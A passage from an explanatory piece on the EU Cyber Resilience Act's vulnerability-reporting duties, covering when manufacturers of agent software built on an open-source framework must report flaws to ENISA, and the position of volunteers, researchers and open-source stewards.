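The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not directly to the public. Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the flaw and what those users can do about it. Serious security incidents affecting a product have similar deadlines, except that the final report is due within a month.

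These duties do not bind an outside researcher. The volunteer in the example isn't a manufacturer, so they may report the flaw to the authorities but don't have to. The same is true of a security company that scans a framework, unless it also sells a product that contains the framework. It would then have a manufacturer's duties for that product.

The Act requires a manufacturer to report a flaw only once it is "actively exploited", meaning there is reliable evidence that someone has maliciously used it on a system without the owner's permission. The volunteer's three tests on a spare machine don't count, and neither does a working demonstration that a researcher sends to the manufacturer. A manufacturer could therefore know about a confirmed flaw in its agent product for weeks without having to report it to ENISA.

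Volunteers who maintain a framework without running it as a business are generally not manufacturers either. Foundations and companies that support open-source software meant for commercial use can be "open-source software stewards", which have lighter duties, including some reporting. A company that sells an agent program built on the framework is responsible for its own product, even if a flaw in it comes from the volunteers' code. From December 2027, the company must also tell the maintainers about flaws it finds in their component and share any fix it develops.

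Aniszczyk and colleagues expect the Act's fines and short deadlines to pressure projects that can't keep up with reports. Manufacturers may fix their own copies of a framework, leaving users to work out which copy has which fixes. A manufacturer could avoid much of that confusion by paying one of the framework's maintainers to review and release the fix.
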